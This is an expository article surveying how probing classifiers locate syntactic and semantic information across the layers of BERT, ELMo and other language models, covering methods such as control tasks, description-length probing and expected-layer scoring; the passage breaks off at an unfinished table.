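# Where BERT, T5 and decoder-only language models encode syntax and meaning across their layers

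## What does it mean to say that a layer holds linguistic information?

Transformer language models such as BERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama are neural networks that turn a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and revise those vectors at each layer in a stack. The models learn only to predict missing or upcoming words, from text that has no labels for nouns or subjects. Yet a small classifier given only the vectors from one layer can often identify a word's part of speech or link a pronoun to the name it stands for, and its accuracy differs from layer to layer. Since the mid-2010s, computational linguists have used these differences to study where in the stack a model represents grammar and where it represents meaning.

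When researchers write that a layer "holds" or "encodes" parts of speech, they usually mean that a given kind of classifier can predict the part-of-speech labels from that layer. "Recoverable" is a more careful word, because the classifier's success does not show whether the model itself uses the information.

### Layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one. These vectors, called word embeddings, make up layer 0. They do not depend on context, so "play" starts with the same vector in a sentence about baseball and in one about Broadway. Older systems such as Word2Vec used only a single vector for each word type, which Millière calls "static" in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). In a transformer, the later layers add context.

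Each layer does two things to a token's vector, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as two additions. Let $x_i^{l-1}$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the layer computes

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

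The attention term brings in information from other tokens. Several attention heads run in parallel. Each compares token $i$ with the tokens it can attend to, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of transformed copies of those tokens' vectors. For example, a head might give "Curie" most of the weight when it updates a later "she". The feed-forward term (FFN) then transforms the result at each position separately.

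Because both steps add to the vector, one running sum passes from the bottom of the stack to the top. This sum is the residual stream. It matters for everything that follows, since the vector at layer 8 contains the embedding plus whatever layers 1 to 8 have written. A classifier that succeeds at layer 8 may be reading something that layer 2 put there and no later layer erased. (In BERT and other early transformers the normalization acts on the sum itself, so the picture of plain addition is only approximate for them.)

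### Three architectures

The models differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In BERT, an encoder-only model, every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. In decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama, a mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the input with attention in both directions, and its decoder generates the output one token at a time, attending to the output so far and to the encoder's final vectors.

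The training task differs too. BERT's training blanks out some of the tokens in a sentence such as "Marie Curie said she was born in Warsaw", perhaps "born", and the model predicts them from the rest. T5's training can blank out a whole span, such as "she was born", and the decoder writes out the missing words. A decoder-only model receives "Marie Curie said she was" and predicts what comes next.

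In a decoder-only model, the mask limits each token's vector to information from that token and the ones before it. At every layer, the vector for "Marie" is the same whether "Curie" or "Antoinette" follows. The vector for "she" can carry a link back to "Marie Curie" but nothing about a later word such as "Warsaw". Comparing such a model with BERT token by token therefore puts it at a slight disadvantage, and a difference between their layer profiles may reflect the mask as much as anything the models have learned.

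### The labels, on one sentence

Linguists annotate sentences at several levels, and probing studies borrow their labels.

| Kind of information | What it marks | In "Marie Curie said she was born in Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of each word | "Warsaw" is a proper noun, "she" a pronoun, "said" a verb, "in" a preposition |
| Constituents | Phrases, and how they nest | "in Warsaw" is a prepositional phrase inside the verb phrase "born in Warsaw" |
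| Dependencies | Which word each word attaches to, and how | "she" attaches to "born" as its subject; "born" attaches to "said" |
| Entity type | The class of thing a name refers to | "Marie Curie" is a person, "Warsaw" a location |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | For "said", Marie Curie is the speaker and the rest is what she said |
| Coreference | Which expressions refer to the same thing | "she" = "Marie Curie" |
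| Relation | A fact that connects two entities | born in (Marie Curie, Warsaw) |

Parts of speech, constituents and dependencies count as syntax. The other rows concern meaning, as does word sense, the choice among a word's dictionary meanings. The levels also differ in how much of the sentence they require. "Warsaw" is a proper noun and a location in almost any context, so a lookup table would get both right. Coreference requires at least two expressions and sometimes a judgement, since "she" could in principle refer to another woman, though few annotators would read it that way. The relation depends on the coreference, because "born in Warsaw" describes Marie Curie only if "she" refers to her. So if relations could be recovered only at deeper layers than parts of speech, the reason might simply be that identifying them takes more steps of combining context.

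### What a probe is

The small classifier is called a probe. The term comes from work on image recognition by Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe is the simplest kind, a linear one. It multiplies the layer's vector $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant for each label, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

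$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs a few thousand annotated sentences through the language model, saves the vectors from one layer, and trains $W$ and $b$ to predict each word's tag. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. Training a new probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Some studies use a probe with one hidden layer instead of a linear one. For labels that connect two words, such as dependencies, the probe receives both words' vectors.

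The researcher freezes the language model while training the probe, so only the probe's weights change. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) includes this freezing in its definition of probing. If training on part-of-speech labels also changed the model's weights, it would add part-of-speech information to the layers, and a high score would no longer show that the information was there beforehand.

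### Present, easy to read out, used

A good probing score at a layer can support three different claims, which early papers often conflated. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that researchers wrote about the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations, often without defining these terms.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the layer's vectors, however complicated, would give the label. For a whole layer, this claim is nearly trivial. The data processing inequality implies that computation cannot add information about the original input, so the raw sentence contains at least as much information about its own syntax as any layer does. A single token's vector, however, can gain information about the sentence, because attention can bring it in from other positions. For example,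 the vector for "she" may well contain more information about its antecedent at layer 5 than at layer 0.

Saying that information is easy to read out of a layer is a stronger claim than saying it is present, and a simple probe tests the stronger claim. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw file contents that also shows a lion. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion in time to react. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 94% of test images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with almost unbroken improvement in between. The network gained no information about the images along the way, but it rearranged what it had into a form a linear classifier could use. Readability can also improve without training. In a small network for recognising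 handwritten digits, the random layers of the untrained model cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

A low probe score shows only that this type of classifier, with this amount of training data, could not predict the label from the layer. The layer may still hold the information, since a more powerful classifier might recover it.

A probe cannot establish on its own that the model uses the information when it predicts words. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its score does not depend on the model's output. Belinkov cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering a vector mid-computation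 and checking whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

### What probes found before BERT

Belinkov traces the method in language research to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word vectors. Researchers began asking about layers soon afterwards, when they studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. These were usually LSTMs, stacked two or four layers deep.

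In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) froze two-layer translation systems and probed the part that encodes the source sentence. Parts of speech were easier to recover from layer 1 than from layer 2 in every language pair they tried. The second layer still improved the translations, so they inferred that higher layers concentrate on meaning, but this was a guess because they had not probed for meaning.

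Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with semantic tags, which distinguish between words that share a part of speech. "Herself", for example, gets one tag in "Sarah bought herself a book" and another in "Sarah herself bought a book". They trained four-layer systems to translate English into five languages. Semantic tagging was better at layer 4 than at layer 1 for every target language except Chinese, while part-of-speech tagging was best at layer 1 for Arabic, Russian and Chinese and at layer 4 for Spanish and French. Semantic tagging accuracy rose by about six percentage points from layer 0 to layer 1 but by only 0.2 to 0.9 points from layer 1 to layer 4 where it rose at all, so most of the gain from context came in the first layer.

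The best-known result of the period comes from ELMo, a two-layer LSTM language model introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). ELMo combines a network that predicts the next word with one that runs backwards and predicts the previous word. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.3% at layer 1 and 96.8% at layer 2. On word senses, layer 2 did better, scoring 69.0 against 67.4 for layer 1, while always guessing a word's first dictionary sense scored 65.9. The differences are in the expected direction on both tasks, but they are small, and two layers are too few to establish much of an ordering.

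Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, looked for finer steps within syntax. For each word they predicted the part of speech and then the labels of the first, second and third constituents above it in the parse tree. For "Warsaw" these would be proper noun, noun phrase, prepositional phrase and verb phrase. They did this for networks with four different training tasks, and the layers with the highest accuracy were these:

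| Training task of the network | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Semantic role labelling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Translation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Language modelling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) is among the later papers that cite this study for a soft hierarchy in which higher syntax sits in deeper layers. Three of the table's rows fit this pattern, but the language model, the closest relative of BERT and GPT-2 in the table, does not, because all four labels peak at layer 2. Its peak was at layer 3 only in a separate test for whether two words share a dependency link.

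The broadest comparison, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues), appeared in August 2018. It covered language models of three designs trained on the same text: LSTMs, a six-layer transformer, and a 16-layer convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through sliding filters. Parts of speech were most recoverable at a low layer in all of them, the first in the four-layer LSTM, the second in the transformer and the third in the convolutional network. Constituents were most recoverable "at or above" those layers, so both may have peaked at the same layer in some models.

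One coreference test used no trained probe. For each of 904 sentences containing a pronoun and its antecedent, it subtracted the average vector of the surrounding phrase from the pronoun's vector, then picked the earlier noun with the most similar vector among those that agreed in number. At the best layers, which were near the top of each model, this method found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases, compared with 47% for choosing the first noun that agreed in number and 64% for a dedicated coreference system. Because no classifier was trained, the result cannot come from a probe that learned the task itself, which makes it perhaps the strongest evidence at the time that the higher layers encode something beyond syntax.

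The transformer in that comparison had two parallel stacks, one with the later words masked and one with the earlier words masked. BERT appeared two months later, with a single stack of 12 or 24 layers and attention in both directions.

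## How is a kind of information assigned to a layer?

A researcher who claims that semantic roles sit deeper in a model than parts of speech needs a number for every layer and a rule that turns those numbers into a depth. The amount of information each layer contains about the label is nearly useless for comparing layers, even though it is the obvious choice and has an exact definition.

### Why counting information does not work

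Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked the argument out in full. Let $T$ be a word's label and $R$ the vector from which a probe predicts it. The information that the vector carries about the label is their mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone sees the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the data processing inequality, a layer's vectors carry no more information about the label than the sentence $S$ does. If every sentence produces different vectors, someone could in principle run the function backwards and recover the sentence, so the vectors carry no less information either. The two amounts must be equal. The condition is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible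 vectors. (The argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

The same reasoning applies to a single token. Once attention has mixed the rest of the sentence into BERT's vector for "she", that vector differs at least slightly between any two sentences, so in principle it identifies the sentence. The mutual information between the vector and a label would therefore rise from layer 0 to layer 1 and then stay flat, for both parts of speech and coreference. The size of this rise would depend on how much the label depends on context, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT.

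Actual probes are imperfect, and they give only a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the strongest probe available. They followed their own advice on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In six of the languages these probes extracted no more part-of-speech information from BERT than from fastText, a set of static word vectors. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. In theory this cannot happen, since BERT's vector identifies the word and hence its fastText vector too. Pimentel and colleagues put it down to finite training data. So even their strong probes were measuring how easily the labels could be extracted. They urged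 the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously but did not attempt it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew a different lesson from the same theorem. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, yet only the plain text is of use to a reader without the key. They concluded that mutual information was the wrong target and turned to usable information, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It starts from a fixed family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes, for example all linear ones, and counts only the uncertainty that the best member of the family can remove:

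$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Unlike mutual information, this quantity can rise as well as fall from one layer to the next. A depth profile therefore shows how easily one kind of probe can extract a label at each layer, and a different kind of probe may give a different profile.

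### What a linear probe and a small neural probe assume

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the vector's components, so it works well only if flat boundaries can separate the labels in the vector space. A small neural probe, usually with one hidden layer, can also combine features, for instance by assigning a label only when two properties occur together. With enough hidden units, it can approximate any continuous function, so it depends little on how the labels are laid out and is limited mainly by its size and training data.

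The usual argument for a linear probe is that it is too weak to work out the labels by itself. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) repeat the usual objection that training a language model does not require linguistic categories to be linearly separable. They also show that if simplicity is the only criterion, the best vectors for a very simple probe on part-of-speech labelling are one-hot vectors, which record only the word's identity. Choosing the most accurate probe instead makes probing the same as ordinary tagging research. They therefore propose plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing the whole curves.

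Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a more principled defence of linear probes. Two models can give identical outputs while their final hidden vectors differ by a change of coordinates (an invertible linear map plus a shift). If a family of probes could read a property in one model but not in the other, it would be measuring the coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families with finitely many degrees of freedom, only polynomials up to some fixed degree avoid this. Linear probes are the degree-one case. The proof concerns the final layer, so it can at best motivate the choice of probes for earlier layers. Degree-two probes can do better when a property depends on a combination of two words' features, as number agreement does. On a task of this kind, a simple degree-two probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points across several sizes of the Pythia model,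 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones available (*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). Many layer studies now report results from both kinds. For example, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested 25 models with both a linear probe and a network of 64 hidden units.

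### Three ways to turn scores into a depth

The simplest rule trains one probe per layer and picks the layer with the highest score:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell} \mathrm{Acc}(\ell)$$

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used two other rules, and their names recur throughout the later literature. Both let a probe see several layers at once. For token $i$, the probe receives a weighted sum of the token's vectors from all layers:

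$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

Training adjusts the numbers $a_0, \dots, a_L$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ together with the probe. The mixing weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to one, so they define an average layer, the centre of gravity:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The other rule, cumulative scoring, trains a series of such probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the rise in score when the probe is allowed to see that layer as well:

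$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}(0{:}\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(0{:}\ell-1)$$

The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

The expected layer is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, averaged over examples that need some context. It excludes examples the probe gets right from layer 0 alone and those it still gets wrong when it can use every layer.

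The three rules can assign the same kind of information to different layers of the same model. The numbers below are an invented example for one task and a model with four layers above the embeddings.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from this layer alone | 70 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 85 | Peak at layer 3 |
| Score from this layer and all below it | 70 | 82 | 88 | 90 | 90 | |
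| Gain over the row above, layer by layer | – | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Expected layer 1.5 |
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Centre of gravity 2.7 |

The gains add up to 20 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 1.5. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.7.

The expected layer is low because more than half of the improvement comes with layer 1, and later layers get credit only for what they add. It measures how much processing a typical example needs before a probe can label it. The peak is higher because the residual stream carries the early gains upward. At layer 3, a single vector holds most of what layers 1 and 2 contributed, plus a little more, in a form that suits the probe. Layer 3 is therefore the best choice for a tagger built on one layer's vectors.

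The centre of gravity describes which layers a probe draws on when it has access to all of them. Layer 4 gets a quarter of the weight here although adding it did not improve the probe's results, because its vectors largely repeat those of layer 3 and the probe loses little by using both. The weights also depend on how long each layer's vectors are, since the probe multiplies each vector by its layer's weight. An average of 2.7 could come from weights concentrated around layer 3 or spread over the whole stack, so Tenney and colleagues also reported how far the weights departed from a uniform spread.

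This disagreement also occurs in real models. In the 24-layer BERT, Tenney and colleagues found most of the gains in layers 1 to 7 and most of the weight in layers 9 to 20. They suspected that shallow cues are enough for many examples, while hard ones need later layers. A gain can also be negative, because a probe can overfit when it receives an extra layer that doesn't help. The expected layer later drew statistical criticism.

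The choice of rule can even reverse the order of two tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann measured each layer's gain over the one directly below it, either as the difference in accuracy or with both layers given to the probe:

$$\mathrm{Acc}([\ell;\, \ell-1]) - \mathrm{Acc}(\ell-1)$$

Averaged over BERT models for seven languages, part-of-speech accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 for words in an unusual part of speech and at layer 3.6 for words in their most frequent one. But the largest gain in accuracy came earlier for the unusual uses, at layer 1.3 against 2.3.

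Papers don't all use the same formula for "expected layer", so it helps to check which one is meant. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) uses the term for an average weighted by each layer's accuracy rather than its gain. Because neighbouring layers have similar accuracies, the result is almost always close to the middle of the stack, which was layer 6 in the paper's 12-layer models. For the invented scores above, this formula gives 2.1, close to the middle layer, 2.

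### Did the probe find the label or learn it?

All three rules take the probe's score at face value. But a probe with enough parameters can memorise that "Warsaw" is a proper noun, using the vector only to recognise the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much room a probe has for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "Warsaw" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. The language model cannot have learned these tags. A probe can get them right on new sentences only by recognising the word and recalling its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

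$$\mathrm{Sel}_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_\ell^{\text{control}}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because the hidden layer mainly helped it memorise the random labels. Dropout, the most common way of regularising such probes, did not help, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 while accuracy on real parts of speech stayed at 97.2%. The case for linear probes was weaker for dependency links, where probes with a hidden layer were clearly more accurate.

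Control tasks have a weakness when used to compare layers. Selectivity rises when the real task gets easier, but also when words become harder to recognise, because control accuracy then falls. In part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy than its first but higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it. If so, the higher selectivity shows that probes rely less on word identity at layer 2, not necessarily that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

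Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorisation is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also pointed out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The prompted probe learned random tags with 74.5% accuracy, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The result casts doubt on the premise that a representation cannot contribute to a random task.

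Researchers still use the measure widely. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy and treats low selectivity as inconclusive. For some tasks, low selectivity is nearly unavoidable. Li and Subramani found values near zero for predicting a word's lexeme (the dictionary word, such as "walk" for "walked"). A word form nearly always has one lexeme, so the real task, like the control, is close to a lookup from word form to label. A control should also match the shortcut that concerns the researcher. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control assigns random labels by position rather than by word.

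### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. Since Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, the length of the message must also account for the probe.

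Their online code does this without sending the probe's weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data run out. Call the blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, and let $n_1$ be the number of labels in the first. The length of the whole message is then

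$$L^{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to $y_i$, the correct label for the vector $x_i$. Voita and Titov used blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. A probe that learns the rule from a few hundred examples saves bits on all the later blocks. One that needs half the corpus to reach the same final accuracy produces a much longer message.

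They tested code length on ELMo's layer 0 with a large probe. The probe's accuracy was 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, wrongly suggesting that the layer encoded the random tags better. The code lengths were 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, correctly showing the reverse. Across ten probe settings, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight and code length in none. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Code length favoured layer 1 every time.

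A variational version of the code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. Starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept between 33 and 75 units per layer for the real tags and between 137 and 481 for the random ones. *Pareto Probing* objects that such a code depends on a prior over the weights, and that the researcher could choose a prior that favours one probe over another. The online code avoids an explicit prior, but the researcher still has to choose the type of probe and how to train it.

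By now several measures have been applied to parts of speech in the same two layers of ELMo:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code length (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Usable information beyond layer 0 (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1, narrowly |

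The studies use different probes and partly different data, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a claim that parts of speech "are in" layer 1 of ELMo is incomplete unless it includes the measure used.

### Choices that move a profile

Some decisions that papers mention only in their set-up sections can shift a layer-by-layer curve as much as the choice of measure does. One is which piece represents a word that the tokenizer has split. The multilingual BERT that Ács and colleagues studied splits 14% of English words but 67% of Finnish ones. Finnish marks case with endings, and at layer 6 a probe for noun case scored 33.0% using a word's first piece and 90.7% using its last. The gap was widest in the lower layers, where accuracy was up to eight times higher with the last piece than with the first, presumably because attention had not yet carried information about the ending back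 to the start of the word. A study that uses first pieces would therefore see case information emerge with depth, while one that uses last pieces would find much of it in the lower layers. Li and Subramani use the last piece, while Hewitt and colleagues average all of them.

Phrases raise the same problem. In edge probing, Tenney and colleagues' format, the probe receives only the vectors inside one or two marked spans, and a small attention mechanism learns to pool each span into one vector. Learned pooling can pick out the informative token, but it also makes the probe more powerful. When Ács and colleagues pooled word pieces with a small recurrent network, the number of trained parameters rose from about 40,000 to 330,000. Averaging adds no parameters, but it can remove the information under study. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*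 (2020) averages a word's vectors over all the sentences in a corpus that contain it. The average is suitable for studying which classes a word can belong to, but not what it means in one sentence.

The layer assigned to a task also depends on how difficult the test examples are. In the invented example, suppose the test set had fewer easy cases, so that layer 1 added 4 points instead of 12 while the other gains stayed the same. The expected layer would move from 1.5 to 1.8 with no change in the model. The same problem affects comparisons between tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. Li and Subramani found that lexemes became harder to predict with depth and inflections (forms such as past tense or plural) did not, but they note that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, which could explain part of the difference. Very easy tasks may not separate representations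 at all. *Pareto Probing* reports that BERT gains little over static vectors when the probe labels single words or single dependency links, but a great deal when the probe has to produce the whole parse.

Finally, much of a task may be solved before any context comes in. With only the embeddings at layer 0, Tenney and colleagues' probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. A curve of plain accuracy therefore mixes two things, how well each layer preserves the identity of the word and what it has added from context. If the first fades with depth while the second holds steady, the curve falls and the label seems to vanish. Hewitt and colleagues separate them with conditional probing, which always gives the probe the layer-0 vector $B$ alongside the layer's own vector $R_\ell$ and subtracts what $B$ achieves with a vector of zeros in the other slot:

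$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\, R_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\, \mathbf{0}])$$

In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ordinary probing showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available at layer 0 declined, while the rest persisted into much deeper layers. Conditional probing also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels but did not change the curves for entities and sentiment. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the natural explanation that the persisting information concerns words used in an unusual part of speech, which cannot be determined from layer 0. In four of their seven BERT models, however, the conditional score peaked earlier for unusual tags than for usual ones.

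## In what order did the first studies find linguistic information in BERT?

In the spring and summer of 2019, four groups published layer-by-layer studies of BERT. They used different tasks and different rules for assigning a depth to each kind of information, but they all worked with the same two model sizes, BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers). Google had trained both on about 3.3 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Every study that tested both parts of speech and coreference found information about parts of speech at shallower layers. The results are less consistent on the order of other information between those two, and on whether the upper layers specialise in meaning.

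### The pipeline in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues trained edge probes on frozen copies of both models for eight tasks. Six cover parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, entity types, semantic roles and coreference. The seventh, semantic proto-role labeling, replaces a single role such as "speaker" with a list of properties, such as whether the participant was aware of the event and whether it still existed afterwards. The eighth, relation classification, identifies the connection between two marked nouns, such as cause and effect between "virus" and "flu".

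For BERT-large, the expected layer (based on the gain from each added layer) and the centre of gravity (based on the mixing weights) were these:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entity types | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
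| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |

The paper's abstract gives the order as "POS tagging, parsing, NER, semantic roles, then coreference", where NER (named entity recognition) means entity types. The numbers fit this order only roughly. Both measures put entity types before dependencies, and centre of gravity also puts semantic roles before dependencies. By centre of gravity, constituents, entity types, semantic roles and dependencies lie within 0.7 of a layer of each other. Both measures do put parts of speech first, and coreference well after all the syntactic tasks.

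Relations and proto-roles have high expected layers but low centres of gravity. The probes' weights for these two tasks were close to uniform, and equal weights across layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of exactly 12, so the low centres don't mean that the information is shallow. The probes also improved with nearly every layer added. For syntactic tasks, by contrast, the weights concentrated on a few layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has difficulty representing the right abstractions for the semantic tasks or semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

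The low expected layers also need careful interpretation. The 3.39 for parts of speech excludes the 89% of tags that the probe got right at layer 0. For entity types, the probe got many examples right once layer 1 was added, then made smaller gains over many later layers. Tenney and colleagues suggested that these later gains might come from finer distinctions, such as that between a place and an organisation.

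BERT-base showed the same general order as BERT-large, with each task at about the same relative depth. Tenney and colleagues called this a "stretching effect". If a task simply needed a fixed number of attention steps, it would sit at the same layer number in both models, so the stretching is a reason not to read the expected layer as a count of those steps.

### An entity label that changes after the semantic role

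Individual sentences vary a good deal around the averages. Tenney and colleagues examined single cases by recording the predictions of successive cumulative probes on BERT-base. One of their sentences begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits".

In this sentence "toronto" is a sports team, and "smoked" means "beat soundly". Probes on the early layers label "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, the usual label for a city. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic role probes correctly label it as the thing that someone "smoked". The entity label changes to organisation between layers 3 and 7. A strict pipeline would have determined the entity type before assigning semantic roles.

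In another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", "China Today" is a broadcaster, which is easy to miss. The predicted part of speech of "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5. The predicted entity type changes from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the probes begin to favour the role of agent in layers 6 to 9. These changes follow the pipeline order.

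Tenney and colleagues interpret the Toronto case as the model revising a low-level decision using higher-level information. The timing is consistent with that interpretation but does not establish it, because each answer comes from a separately trained probe, and the words "smoked" and "playoffs" could inform the answers about role and entity type independently. The example shows that an individual sentence need not follow the average order. It is harder to say how often sentences depart from that order, because the researchers used a heuristic to pick out ambiguous sentences.

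### Ten sentence-level tests

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, asked the same question about whole sentences. They used the SentEval toolkit's ten probing tasks, which its creators had sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic tasks. Their probe used only one vector from each layer of BERT-base, the one for the special token that BERT places at the start of every input. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

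| What the probe has to predict | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Score there | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
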